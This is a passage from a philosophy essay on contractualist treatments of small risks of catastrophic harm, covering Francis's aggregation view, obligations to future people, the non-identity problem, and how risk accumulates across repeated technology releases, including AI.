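In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) offers a theory meant to do both. In his main case, 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. You know everyone's name, and you can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. The expected deaths are 100 Texans and 800 New Yorkers. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans, but Francis argues for removing the risk to the New Yorkers.

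Francis objects to the ex ante view with a case in which a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-10,000 risk of death. If risks that small are irrelevant to certain death, you have to save Ted and let 800 people die, which Francis finds plainly false. Frick would handle such numbers with a separate principle about well-being. Francis replies that this principle would have to add up deaths without letting headaches outweigh a death. Such a principle would already be a working theory of partial aggregation under risk, so it is unclear why anyone would need the ex ante view as well.

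Francis argues against the ex post view using three lotteries with 100 million tickets, in which whoever holds the winning ticket dies. In each case, you can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger.

- In Fair Lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each.
- In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds 99 million tickets and nobody else has any.
- In Single-Person Fair Lottery, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else has any.

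On partial aggregation, an ex post theorist must stop Unfair Lottery, because broken fingers cannot outweigh Ted's near-certain death. Fair Lottery carries the same 99% chance that somebody dies, so the ex post theorist must stop it too. But nobody has to stop a lottery in which only Bill is at risk. People may also drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, even though car travel in the United States causes about one fatal injury for every ten million journeys.

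Bill has the same one-in-100-million risk whether he is the only entrant in the lottery or one of 99 million. Yet on the ex post view, the broken fingers count only when he is alone. Francis thinks this violates the separateness of persons. If one person's headache can't gain importance from other people's headaches, Bill's small risk shouldn't gain importance from other people's risks. An ex post theorist could answer that the strong claim belongs to whoever will die, who is a real person. But if that person is Bill, either he has the same strong claim when he is the only entrant, which would sometimes make it wrong to drive to the hospital, or his claim depends on how many others enter.

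The same principle extends the argument from the New York lottery to the shared risk. If a New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk of death is relevant when 800 people are sure to die, it must stay relevant when that person is the only one in danger, and when all eight million will live or die together. So even a small risk of death is relevant when weighed against certain death, and 800 expected deaths outweigh 100.

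Francis and Curran disagree most directly here. For an ex post theorist of the kind Curran describes, a citizen's complaint can become irrelevant just because the citizens' risks are linked, since the link changes what Arthur can expect to achieve. Francis rules that out. His argument is weaker against someone who would save the 800 New Yorkers only because 800 people are certain to die. That person could accept the lottery verdict and still favour the Texans when the risk is shared, but would then need another explanation of why headaches don't add up to a death, which Francis leaves as a challenge.

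### How a small risk can count without taking over

Francis separates three things that philosophers usually treat as a single measure of a claim's strength. Francis can therefore treat a tiny risk of death as relevant to certain death without letting it override every lesser complaint, as certain death does.

| What a claim can do | What this depends on | A tiny risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Stay relevant against a stronger claim | The worst harm the person might suffer | Does this well |
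| Make weaker claims irrelevant | The person's expected loss | Does this poorly |
| Add weight to the total | The person's expected loss | Adds very little |

The New Yorkers' claims therefore stay relevant to the Texans' claims, but Bill's claim doesn't make the claims about broken fingers irrelevant. The proposal also handles Curran's remote island case. The islander's complaint counts, but it can't exclude the passengers' complaints about lost time, which together outweigh it.

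Francis admits that his view has an implication that is hard to accept. Suppose somebody will kill one Californian picked at random unless you stop it, but you could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. No single Californian's claim is strong enough to make the migraines irrelevant, so on this view, with enough Texans, you should prevent the migraines and let someone die. To make this easier to accept, Francis uses the example of the screens on aircraft seats. He estimates that making them could cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, based on their share of the world economy and estimates of deaths from air pollution, and it isn't obvious that manufacturers have to stop. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if a chemical from the factories were instead sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

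Steuwer had already raised a different problem for the idea that tiny risks of death stay relevant. Suppose you can save only one of two strangers, and saving one of them means calling an ambulance that puts a third person at a tiny risk of death. If that risk is relevant to a death, it breaks the tie, and you are required to save the stranger who doesn't need the ambulance. Most people would find that requirement excessive, but it is a much less serious error than leaving 800 people to die.

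### One dying patient and eight billion others

In a variant of Release, the technology would only cure one dying patient, but with probability p it would still kill all eight billion people, including the patient. The patient would have 40 years left if cured, and everyone else has 40 years left already. If p is one in a million, the patient's complaint against withholding the cure amounts to almost exactly 40 years of expected life, and everyone else's complaint against release amounts to 21 minutes each. Compared one by one, the patient's complaint is about a million times as strong. The ex ante view therefore favours release, which risks 8,000 expected deaths to save one life.

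Ex ante discounting would also favour releasing the patient at much larger risks. The patient gains (1 − p)h from release and each other person loses ph, so the patient has the stronger complaint until p reaches one half. Partial aggregation lowers this limit by an amount that depends on how strong a complaint must be, relative to the strongest, to count. For the table, I assume a rough threshold of one hundredth of the strongest complaint.

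| Method | Release is favoured while p is below | Expected deaths at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing complaints one by one | 1 in 2 | 4 billion |
| Partial aggregation with discounted complaints | About 1 in 100 | About 79 million |
| Francis's view | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

As in the original Release case, an ex post view gives extra protection only if it counts expected deaths, as Otsuka's does. Under partial aggregation with discounted complaints, if p rises slightly and crosses the threshold, eight billion complaints that had counted for nothing begin to count, and the verdict reverses at once.

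One dying patient can also change a decision that affects many other people. Suppose that p is one in a million and that a billion people would each gain an hour from the technology, after allowing for the risk, while seven billion would gain nothing and each lose 21 minutes of expected life. Comparing complaints one by one favours release, because an hour outweighs 21 minutes. Partial aggregation favours withholding, because 21 minutes is surely relevant to an hour and the seven billion losses add up to more than twice the total gain. But if the technology would also cure the patient, Voorhoeve's rule combined with Curran's treatment of small risks makes everyone else's complaints irrelevant, so the makers should release it. On Francis's view, the seven billion complaints still count and the makers should withhold it.

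Most people would regard a one-in-a-million risk to all humanity as far too great to accept to save one life. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, takes it to be an ordinary moral intuition that one death is better than five million people each bearing a one-in-a-million risk of death. The one-patient version puts 1,600 times as many people at that risk. However, Norcross uses the intuition to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death, so contractualists can't simply adopt it. Francis's view avoids that conclusion but produces a cyclic ranking, in which one known death is better than the five million risks, the five million risks are better than a sufficiently large number of headaches, and those headaches are better than the known death. Francis points out that partial aggregation already produces such cycles in cases without risk.

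Defenders of the ex ante view have other replies. Frick could appeal to his separate principle about well-being, and Steuwer compares such cases to those involving rights, which many philosophers think we may override to prevent a catastrophe. But in the one-patient case, release would almost certainly kill no one. To override the patient's complaint, Steuwer would have to treat 8,000 expected deaths as catastrophic.

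They could also ask people for their agreement earlier, before anyone knows who will fall ill. Each person then has a one-in-eight-billion chance of being the patient and would face a one-in-a-million risk from the cure. A rule permitting release would increase everyone's risk of death, so everyone should reject it. Francis reports a similar suggestion by Otsuka about the Texans and New Yorkers, that a government might justify saving the greater expected number as a policy that is in everybody's interest in advance. But by the time the makers act, the patient is dying and has a complaint worth 40 years. Frick judges each action by the complaints people have at the time, as he does with the trapped miner.

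In the original version of Release, Francis's view is no stricter than the ordinary ex ante view. People who benefit in expectation from the whole package have no claim against it, so there are no claims to add up. His proposal protects people who bear a risk for someone else's benefit.

### From helping people to endangering them

Arthur and the person choosing between Texans and New Yorkers decide whom to protect from dangers they didn't create, whereas the makers in Release would create the danger themselves. Harry's duty to cross the road doesn't show that someone else may put him in the road. A person who must accept a small risk to save a life might still object when a company imposes such a risk on them.

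Steuwer's argument for tolerating small risks has the same gap. He says that if a victim of the roulette wheel would not have been allowed to save themselves because Johnson would lose a leg, they cannot complain that a neutral third party failed to save them. But the government put the wheel over California, so it did more than fail to save the victim.

But some cases in this debate involve creating new risks. In one, an airline endangers an islander. In another, a driver taking someone with a broken finger to hospital endangers pedestrians. If those acts are permissible, creating a small risk can't be wrong in itself.

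Giving extra weight to risks that people create would not reverse the result in the one-patient case unless the weight were about a million. Suppose a risk that someone creates counted a thousand times as much as one they fail to remove. At a one-in-a-million risk, each person's complaint would rise from 21 minutes to about two weeks, still only a thousandth of the patient's 40 years. An absolute ban on creating risks would reverse the result, but it would also rule out the drive to hospital.

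The important difference between that drive and the release is the number of people at risk. The driver's chance of killing anyone is tiny, whereas the makers would accept 8,000 expected deaths. Francis can use that difference both when people create risks and when they choose whom to help, but a contractualist who compares complaints one by one cannot use it in either case.

### The Trinity test

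The comparisons so far hold whether p is an objective chance or only a measure of what people know. In the first atomic bomb test, called Trinity, the two differed. Some physicists in the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that most of them thought this very unlikely and that three of them examined the question more closely. In their 1946 report, the three supported that judgment but described further work as "highly desirable", partly because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test had already taken place in July 1945, when the people in charge did not know, as we now do, that ignition was impossible.

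Steuwer discounts complaints only by objective chance, and here that chance was zero. His account of coin tosses doesn't change this, because a slightly different toss might have produced a different result, but the atmosphere would not have ignited however the physicists had set off the bomb. If complaints depend on objective chance, nobody could object to the test because of this danger, even if the physicists had never checked. If ignition had been certain, everyone on Earth would have had a full-strength complaint. Neither conclusion could have helped the physicists, who didn't know which situation they were in.

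Steuwer doesn't intend the view to work that way. He thinks contractualism has to guide people by their evidence, because judging risky acts by their actual results wouldn't help people make decisions. When people know an objective chance, their confidence should match it. When they don't know the mechanism behind a risk, as with a vaccine's rare side effect, any evidence about the mechanism should influence what they do. This doesn't settle how to turn several possible chances into one complaint.

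The natural method is to average the possible chances, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the physicists had thought there was a one-in-a-million probability that ignition was certain, and that otherwise it was impossible. The average chance would then be one in a million, the figure the ordinary ex ante view would use. The alternative is to give full weight to the complaints people would have if they were doomed, but that would prohibit any act that might conceivably doom everyone.

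Steuwer's reason for protecting the Californian with the fatal gene doesn't apply to the Trinity test. In the gene case, the government knows that someone is doomed, and better information would reveal a conflict between that person's interests and other people's. Before Trinity, nobody knew whether anyone was doomed, and better information would have shown either that the test would kill everyone or that it would kill no one, so people's interests would not have conflicted. A defender of an objective view can therefore advise the physicists only to use their best estimate, as Frick would.

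The distinction between chance and ignorance is more useful for deciding whether to wait. If a catastrophe depends on a fixed fact that nobody has yet established, further research might show whether the danger is real, whereas if it depends on real chance, research can only measure the risk more accurately. Makers who think that p mostly reflects their own ignorance may therefore have more to gain from waiting.

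## What future people can object to, 2003 to 2025

The eight billion people in Release are all alive when the makers decide, but the decision also affects people who don't exist yet. Later generations would have to live with any lasting damage from the technology, such as poisoned soil, but they would never exist if it killed everyone. A contractualist looks for people who could object, and extinction leaves fewer of them than lasting damage does.

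### If nobody comes after us

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent many people from existing, it would end civilisation and rational life, it would bring pain or early death to the people then alive, and it might cause them psychological harm, such as despair at having no successors. She argues that contractualists can appeal only to what living people would suffer.

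Someone who never exists loses nothing, because there is nobody to bear the loss. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, agrees with Finneron-Burns that the standpoint of a future person should not include an interest in coming into existence. If it did, a couple who decided against having another child would face a complaint about the loss of a whole life, and hardly any of their own reasons could outweigh it.

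Contractualists do not count the end of civilisation itself as grounds for objection, because they accept only objections that people make on their own behalf. Scanlon's example is a plan to build a theme park in the Grand Canyon. Someone could object to losing the chance to enjoy the landscape, but not on the ground that the canyon is valuable in itself. Similarly, a living composer could object to losing her future audience, but nobody could object on behalf of music.

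On this view, extinction would wrong no one if everybody freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. Release is different because people would die. Even if death came too suddenly for despair, each person's complaint would still amount to 21 minutes at a risk of one in a million. Fear could add to that complaint. People who know about the risk may worry whether or not the catastrophe happens, so their worry isn't multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. An hour of worry over a lifetime would be nearly three times as great a burden as the risk. The makers could prevent the worry by keeping the risk secret, but that would hardly make the release easier to justify.

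Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to everyone was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it would also end everything humanity might have gone on to do. But that step barely strengthens each person's complaint. For a person with 40 years left, a one-in-a-million chance of the first war reduces life expectancy by about 20.8 minutes, and the same chance of the second reduces it by 21. Killing the last 1% adds 13 seconds to each complaint, or less if the survivors of the first war would have miserable lives.

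Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters. Some think extinction is exactly as bad as the dying it involves, and Finneron-Burns's contractualism has much the same result. Others also count the loss of whatever would have followed. A few think a world without people would be better, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

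### A value owed to no one

Johann Frick, who defended the ex ante view in the vaccine case, looked outside contractualism for a reason to prevent extinction. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two accounts of this reason. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value.

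The first answer conflicts with the intuition of neutrality, a common view discussed by Frick that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy". If a change harms existing people but also adds new ones, the neutral addition can cancel out the harm, so the change as a whole no longer counts as worse.

The two answers treat Release very differently. Suppose eight trillion more people would live if humanity survived. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then prevents eight million lives in expectation, a thousand times the expected deaths. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible must count all of these lives. Valuing humanity in Frick's second way doesn't require this, because on that view extinction destroys one valuable thing, humanity, however many people it would have contained. Similarly, a person can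 care about the survival of tigers without wanting as many tigers as possible.

This gives Frick a reason against extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's complaint, but it is hard to use in a decision about a small risk. The makers would presumably discount the loss of humanity by its improbability too, and they have no common unit for comparing the discounted loss with each person's 21 minutes or with the benefits of the technology. Nobody is entitled to demand that they give this reason a particular weight, because they don't owe humanity's survival to anyone.

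Frick also leaves open what "the survival of humanity" means. *‘Humanity’*, a later paper, expresses doubt that most people, when pressed, mean simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members. If so, a catastrophe that left people alive but destroyed their institutions and culture might count as a partial loss of humanity, and Frick's reason might also apply to lasting damage.

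### People who owe their existence to the damage

Lasting damage seems easier for a contractualist to handle, because there will be people who suffer from it, but Parfit raised a difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living slightly for a century but involves burying nuclear waste. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which has no effects until it kills them at about 40. Their lives are still worth living.

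Energy policies affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. After several centuries, no one alive would have existed without this policy. The people who die because of it therefore cannot say that it made them worse off, although choosing it seems to wrong them.

This is the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to two ideas, that what is bad must be bad for someone and that any particular person could easily never have existed. Together they suggest that we can do no wrong when our choices determine who will exist. The problem is separate from discounting because non-identity removes the complaint altogether, even if the community knows for certain that the earthquake will come.

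Rahul Kumar offered a contractualist reply in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003). Contractualists judge principles from standpoints, which they can describe without knowing who will occupy them. For example, we can work out what employers owe employees without naming anyone. An employee whose employer fails in those duties is wronged because she is an employee, whatever else is true of her. Kumar thinks future people have claims in the same way. Anyone living after the earthquake can object as someone the community exposed to an early death for the sake of small benefits to itself.

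Kumar later extended the argument to risk. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar says they still put their child at risk, even though waiting would have given them a different child. Risk depends on what people know when they act, and the couple knew only that they would have some child or other.

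Another difficulty, which Parfit had anticipated, is that a person whose life is short but good might be glad that his parents conceived him when they did, and might waive any right his parents had violated. Kumar agrees that such people cannot wholly regret the decision that produced them, but he thinks they can still blame the people who made it for showing too little concern for whoever would come later.

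### Does the complaint belong to anyone?

Martin argues that Kumar's reply can be read in two ways and that neither works. On one reading, the type "future person" has the reason to object, but contractualists are supposed to justify themselves to people, and a type isn't a person. If an actual employee wanted something quite different from what we expect employees to want, we should consider her reasons, not the typical employee's.

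Or perhaps each actual person has a reason to object because the policy is bad for people of her type. Martin tests this idea with a case about two treatments for a painful disease. A is better but expensive, and B is cheaper. Each works only for patients with certain medical characteristics, so the two programmes would treat different people. If the authorities choose B, "future patients" as a type will be worse off than under A. But a patient whom only B can help has every reason to welcome the choice, and it would be odd to say that she can object because some other patient would have done better.

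Martin thinks the ex ante view does not help Kumar with the energy policy. Martin accepts that if nobody knows which treatment suits a certain patient, choosing B gives her a worse prospect, and she can object to that. But the patient is one person who, for all we know, could end up in either group. This is not true of any future person, because each energy choice produces a different population, one living with the buried waste and the other without it.

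Martin seems right that ignorance about future people doesn't make the same person exist in both futures. Kumar can reply that the couple in his example had no particular child in mind either, and most people think the couple took a risk with their child. But even if the couple acted badly, they may not have wronged the child. Corey Katz's *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018) accepts that contractualists can avoid the non-identity problem by deliberating about general principles, but argues that this shows only that the act is wrong impersonally, not that it wrongs a particular person.

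Kumar has a practical reason for wanting more than an impersonal wrong. People usually give the duties they owe to each other priority over other moral considerations. If duties to the future are owed to nobody, a government could refuse to limit climate change because living people would lose their jobs, and claim that it was ranking its obligations correctly. A government could set aside Frick's value of humanity in the same way.

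Scanlon is sympathetic to Kumar's approach. In a 2021 reply to critics, he wrote that the relevant objections are those anyone would have in a certain position, including living in bad conditions that a policy caused. It wasn't obvious to him that such people have no objection, but he added, "I do not have a worked-out view of the matter".

Martin suggests exploring further complaints that don't compare a person's life with an alternative. Someone who dies at 40 could object that 40 years falls short of a decent lifespan, even if she could not have lived longer. Accepting such complaints would give future people grounds to object. It would also require contractualists to say what counts as decent, and to explain why a child in a poor family, who may fall short of the same standard, has no similar complaint against loving parents.

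### Two ways to discount

If future people have complaints, an ex ante contractualist still has to decide how to discount them. Suppose the technology in Release is worth one extra day of good life to each person now alive. It is harmless to them, but it has a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently contaminating the environment and shortening every later life from 80 years to 60. People born later get no benefit from it.

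One method is to consider particular possible people. Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator use it in *If contractualism, then AMF* (2023), a Rethink Priorities post. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. They note that a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even one couple has about 700 quadrillion possible combinations. Fischer concludes that each possible person has only a minute chance of existing and therefore an "infinitesimally weak claim to aid".

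For someone who is sure to exist, the expected loss from the contamination is 20 years divided by 10,000, or 17.5 hours. If a couple will have one child and all 700 quadrillion possible combinations are equally likely, each possible child's complaint shrinks to less than a ten-trillionth of a second. By 2200 the parents' own existence would also be improbable, so the real figure would be far smaller.

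Fischer describes this as generous to future people, since many contractualists deny that merely possible people have any claims. But its consequences are very hard to accept. Even if the contamination were certain, each possible child would have a complaint of less than a billionth of a second. A one-second benefit to a single living person would outweigh it, although everyone born afterwards would lose 20 years. I think most contractualists would say the mistake is to treat the improbability of a person's existence like the improbability of a harm. Whoever is alive in 2200 will have lost 20 years, and that loss is no smaller because their parents might have had a different child.

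The other method starts from a standpoint such as "anyone alive in 2200". On Kumar's view, the complaint depends on how likely the harm is to befall someone in that position. It is then the full 17.5 hours, the same as for a present person facing the same prospect. Neither the date nor the low probability that any particular child will exist changes this.

It may still be right to discount a complaint for the chance that nobody will occupy the standpoint. If there were an even chance that humanity would die out before 2200 for some unrelated reason, it would be natural to halve the complaint to about nine hours. Otherwise people in a city that will probably never be built would have complaints as strong as those of people in London. But this discount is for the chance that nobody will be there, which is usually much smaller than the chance that any particular person won't be.

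The choice of method can decide whether the makers may release the technology. If we consider particular possible people, a day's benefit to the living prevails however probable contamination is. The makers have to withhold the technology at risks above about one in 7,300 if we consider standpoints instead, because a future person's complaint then outweighs that day's benefit.

### Why the number of future people drops out

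If the chance of contamination is one in 10,000, a living person's complaint against withholding the technology is worth 24 hours, and a future person's complaint against releasing it is worth 17.5 hours. When complaints are compared one by one, the living person's is stronger, however many people the contamination would harm.

| Who would lose 20 years | Strongest complaint from a future standpoint | All expected losses added together |
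|---|---|---|
| One caretaker at a disposal site | 17.5 hours | 17.5 hours |
| One generation of eight billion | 17.5 hours | 16 million years |
| A thousand such generations | 17.5 hours | 16 billion years |

The living gain about 22 million years in total. A utilitarian would therefore release the technology if it endangered one later generation, but withhold it if it endangered a thousand. An ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one by one would release it in both cases, because on this view a risk to everyone who will ever live weighs no more than the same risk to the caretaker alone.

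Even when we consider particular possible people, the number of people affected still doesn't matter. Possible people vastly outnumber actual ones, but their complaints are tiny, and contractualism doesn't add complaints together, whatever their size.

Partial aggregation would change the verdict here, because 17.5 hours is surely close enough to 24 for the complaints to count. Fischer and his collaborator think contractualists can get part of the way to this without adding complaints together. Suppose you can save either Nora from death or some other people from permanent paraplegia, but not both. They argue that if there is one other person, you should save Nora. If there are two, ignoring the second person would treat them as though they were not there, so you should give the group more of a chance, perhaps through a lottery weighted in Nora's favour. As the group grows, you eventually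 have to save it outright. They don't think this works for paper cuts, which are too trivial to set against a death.

A reader of the post objected that saving Nora doesn't ignore the second person, because you consider that person's claim and find it weaker than Nora's. This criticism seems fair. An extra person can break a tie, but there is no tie between death and paraplegia or between 24 hours and 17.5 hours.

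Counting future people also raises Martin's question again. To multiply the 17.5 hours by eight trillion, a contractualist has to attribute a complaint to each of eight trillion people, but there is only one complaint to count if only the type can object.

### Broken glass in the woods

In the online discussion of the Rethink Priorities post, a reader raised an example of Parfit's. A camper leaves broken bottles unburied in the woods, and twenty years later a child steps on the glass and cuts her foot badly. Any particular person's chance of stepping on the glass is tiny, so contractualists seem to see no moral value in burying it. The reader suggested setting aside puzzles about future people by supposing that the victim is already alive when the camper leaves.

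The reply was that contractualists can call the camper callous, uncaring or indecent. But they can't say that the child could reasonably reject a principle that exposed her to the glass if burying it meant neglecting a living person's weighty interest. Since nothing weighty is normally at stake when someone tidies a campsite, they can condemn the camper in any realistic situation.

That answer gives the right verdict on the camper, but it relies on the camper's character rather than on any objection the child could make. It also gives no guidance on how much trouble the camper should take, or on what to do when the danger is greater and the burden of preventing it isn't trivial. A contractualist who uses standpoints can do better. Suppose burying the glass takes two minutes, a thousand people will walk there over the years, one of them will cut a foot, and the injury is as bad as losing a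 week of good life.

| Who objects | Chance of injury | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Any person now alive, if all are equally likely to be hurt | 1 in 8 billion | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
| Anyone who walks in these woods | 1 in 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Whoever steps on the glass | Certain | One week |

A walker's complaint is five times the burden of burying the glass, so the camper has to bury it, without any appeal to callousness. But the table also shows how much this result depends on how the walker's position is described. "Whoever steps on the glass" is also a position, and a contractualist who accepts that description has adopted the ex post view. Kumar says the choice of description depends partly on what people can know when they act and partly on what is morally defensible. The camper can know that people walk in the woods, which counts against the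 first row. He can also know that someone will probably get hurt, so knowledge alone doesn't rule out the third row.

### What donors can do for the future

Fischer and his collaborator mainly ask whether a contractualist donor should buy bednets or try to prevent human extinction. They begin with a case like Frick's trapped miner. You can remove either one person's 50% risk of dying in the next hour or a 1% risk for each of 200 others. On the ex ante view, you should probably help the one, although helping the 200 would save more lives in expectation.

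For people now alive, the post uses Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for extinction by an asteroid and one in 30 for the most serious man-made threat apart from AI. It assumes that a donor could reduce either risk by one part in 10,000. Someone with 40 years left would then gain at most an eighth of a second of expected life from the asteroid reduction and 70 minutes from the other. If a bednet lowered an unusually vulnerable child's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, a figure from the online discussion, a child with 60 years ahead would gain about 66 days. According to the post, the result would reverse if the AI risk to living people and the reduction in it were both large enough.

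It also considers fates worse than death. A person whose chance of 50 years of torture falls from 0.02% to 0.01% might have a stronger claim than someone whose chance of dying falls from 20% to 10%. On a simple calculation, this requires the torture to be more than a thousand times as bad as death. Fischer and his collaborator accept such comparisons in principle but think contractualists may dismiss sufficiently improbable harms as irrelevant. They imagine telling a child with malaria that reducing an already tiny chance of future torture was more important. They argue that contractualists discount to justify themselves to others, not to satisfy the axioms of a decision theory. That is reasonable, but it replaces multiplying harm by probability with a cutoff, which they don't specify.

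Some readers doubted that contractualism supports bednets either. One imagined a patient, Mary, who is certain to die without a cure that costs a billion dollars, or about $3 from each American. Spending the billion on nets would save many lives, but nobody who might receive a net has a claim comparable to Mary's. Fischer answered that contractualists might let smaller risks of death add up, or might choose only among projects donors already take seriously. He called the neglect of statistical victims bad but not a dealbreaker, and said he was defending the claim that contractualism favours bednets, not contractualism itself.

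In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* (2025), Curran reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the improbability of anyone's existence. She grants future people the same kinds of complaints as living people and holds the size of the population fixed. Their complaints are still weak because a donor can change each person's prospects only very slightly, as in her case of the ten patients. Even a fairly reliable project, such as bringing scientific and social progress forward by five years, might improve each later life too little to compete with saving someone now.

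She sees that this also threatens ordinary precautions. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or pay for a treatment that will save a patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But if everyone has 40 years left, each resident's complaint is worth about a week of life, while Donald's is worth 40 years. The ex post view doesn't help the residents either, because they would all die together, so the chance that anyone dies is still only 0.05%.

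Curran's first solution is to judge a whole programme of precautions. If a government protected 10,000 such cities from independent volcanoes instead of treating 10,000 patients, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one volcano erupted and the programme saved a city. An ex post contractualist could then justify the programme to the patients. With 2,000 cities, the chance would be only 63%, and the complaints in favour of the programme would be noticeably weaker than a dying patient's. Curran suggests that partial aggregation could make up for this weakness. She also admits that a government could add a useless project to a successful programme and claim the same justification for it.

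Her other solution depends on why the chance of saving anyone is small. A good evacuation plan will work whenever the volcano erupts, so the longer the plan stays in place, the more likely it is to save somebody, including people who don't exist yet. Curran thinks attempts to prevent catastrophes in the very far future are different, because their chance of success is small mainly due to our ignorance of what our actions will do, and taking a longer view doesn't reduce that ignorance.

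The makers of a contaminating technology have more control than Curran's donors, but perhaps not complete control. Suppose that if they withheld it, there is a 90% chance that somebody else would release it a few years later with the same risk. Withholding it would then reduce the danger to people in 2200 by only a tenth, and a future person's complaint against release would fall from 17.5 hours to 1.75. A contractualist can resist this calculation because contractualism is about which principles everyone should follow, and a principle against such releases would apply to the later makers too.

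## Irreversible harm and repeated gambles

The complaints in Release already reflect the permanence of extinction, since nobody could give back the 40 years that a person stands to lose. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time is linear. If permanence matters in addition to the size of the harm, it must be because people can no longer take another gamble, correct the mistake or compensate anyone.

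### Thirty-five releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that people ask themselves what probability of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He called the answer a person's Faust parameter and put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

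Suppose the releases follow each other quickly, and each successful one adds a good year to the life of someone with 40 years left. Taken alone, each release is a good gamble for that person. A 98% chance of an extra year is an expected gain of 0.98 years, and a 2% chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 0.8 years, so the net expected gain is about 66 days. Makers who repeat this calculation for each of 35 releases will approve them all.

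| Number of releases | Chance that everyone is still alive | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0 |
| 1 | 98% | 40.2 |
| 9 | 83% | 40.9 |
| 20 | 67% | 40.1 |
| 35 | 49% | 37.0 |

The makers' mistake was to enter the loss as 40 years every time, not to multiply harm by probability. Someone who has survived nine releases has 49 years to lose, and a 2% risk of losing them cancels out the benefit of a tenth release. An ex ante contractualist who updates the stakes after each release will therefore stop at nine. The earlier releases are also worse than they look, because a permanent catastrophe takes away the gains from every later release. If a failure gave each person only one bad year, those later gains would still be available.

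Judging the series as a whole does not always count against the policy, even for someone who accepts the 2% risk. If the releases come a year apart and each one replaces the year that has just passed, a person with 40 years left always has 40 to lose, so every release is a good gamble for them. Under the policy they can expect 49 more years instead of 40, although humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 releases. The strongest complaint comes from children born while the policy is in force. A child with 80 years ahead could expect to live only 49, and that loss of 31 years outweighs an older person's gain of nine.

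These figures assume that the risks are independent. If the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact that all the technologies share, then they are all safe if the first one is, and the total risk stays at 2%. Physicists' fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was of this kind, since a second identical bomb could not have done so if the first had not. Earlier successes are much weaker evidence of safety when each new technology is more powerful than the last.

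### One release or a general permission

Contractualists have their own reason to consider the whole series of gambles. In Suikkanen's account of ex post contractualism, they compare principles by imagining worlds where people have adopted different ones. A principle that lets makers impose a 2% risk for a given benefit applies whenever someone can offer that benefit, so people have to live with all the releases it permits.

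This makes a large difference when each release helps someone different. Suppose a million patients like the one in the one-patient version of Release appear one after another, and curing each exposes everyone to a one-in-a-million risk of death. On the ex ante view, the patient's complaint is stronger than anyone else's each time, so every release is permitted, and by the end there is a 63% chance that everyone has died. But anyone considering this permission in advance would have only a one-in-8,000 chance of being one of the patients, so everyone should reject it.

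Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that repeating a permissible risk cannot make it impermissible. He imagines a victim who has swallowed poison and has a headache. One antidote is certain to save the victim's life but does nothing for the headache. Another also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of not working at all. Most people would allow you to bring the second antidote. If you may bring it once, Dougherty argues, you may bring it to each of a long line of victims. With enough victims, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die so that the others can be free of headaches. Most people also think it wrong to let someone die to cure other people's headaches. Dougherty concludes that the two convictions are inconsistent, but he doesn't say which to give up.

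Derek Parfit suggested that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when they will take it very many times. Dougherty replies with the example of someone who has left home and isn't sure the gas is off. Whether to go back on Tuesday depends on Tuesday's risk and inconvenience, regardless of what the person did last week.

That is right about the gas, but Dougherty assumes that one gamble does not affect what is at stake in the next. He contrasts the antidotes with a lifeboat that has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child on board, a chance that doubles with each further child. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not. Extinction resembles the lifeboat more than the gas, because the same people face every release and each release puts at risk whatever they have gained before it.

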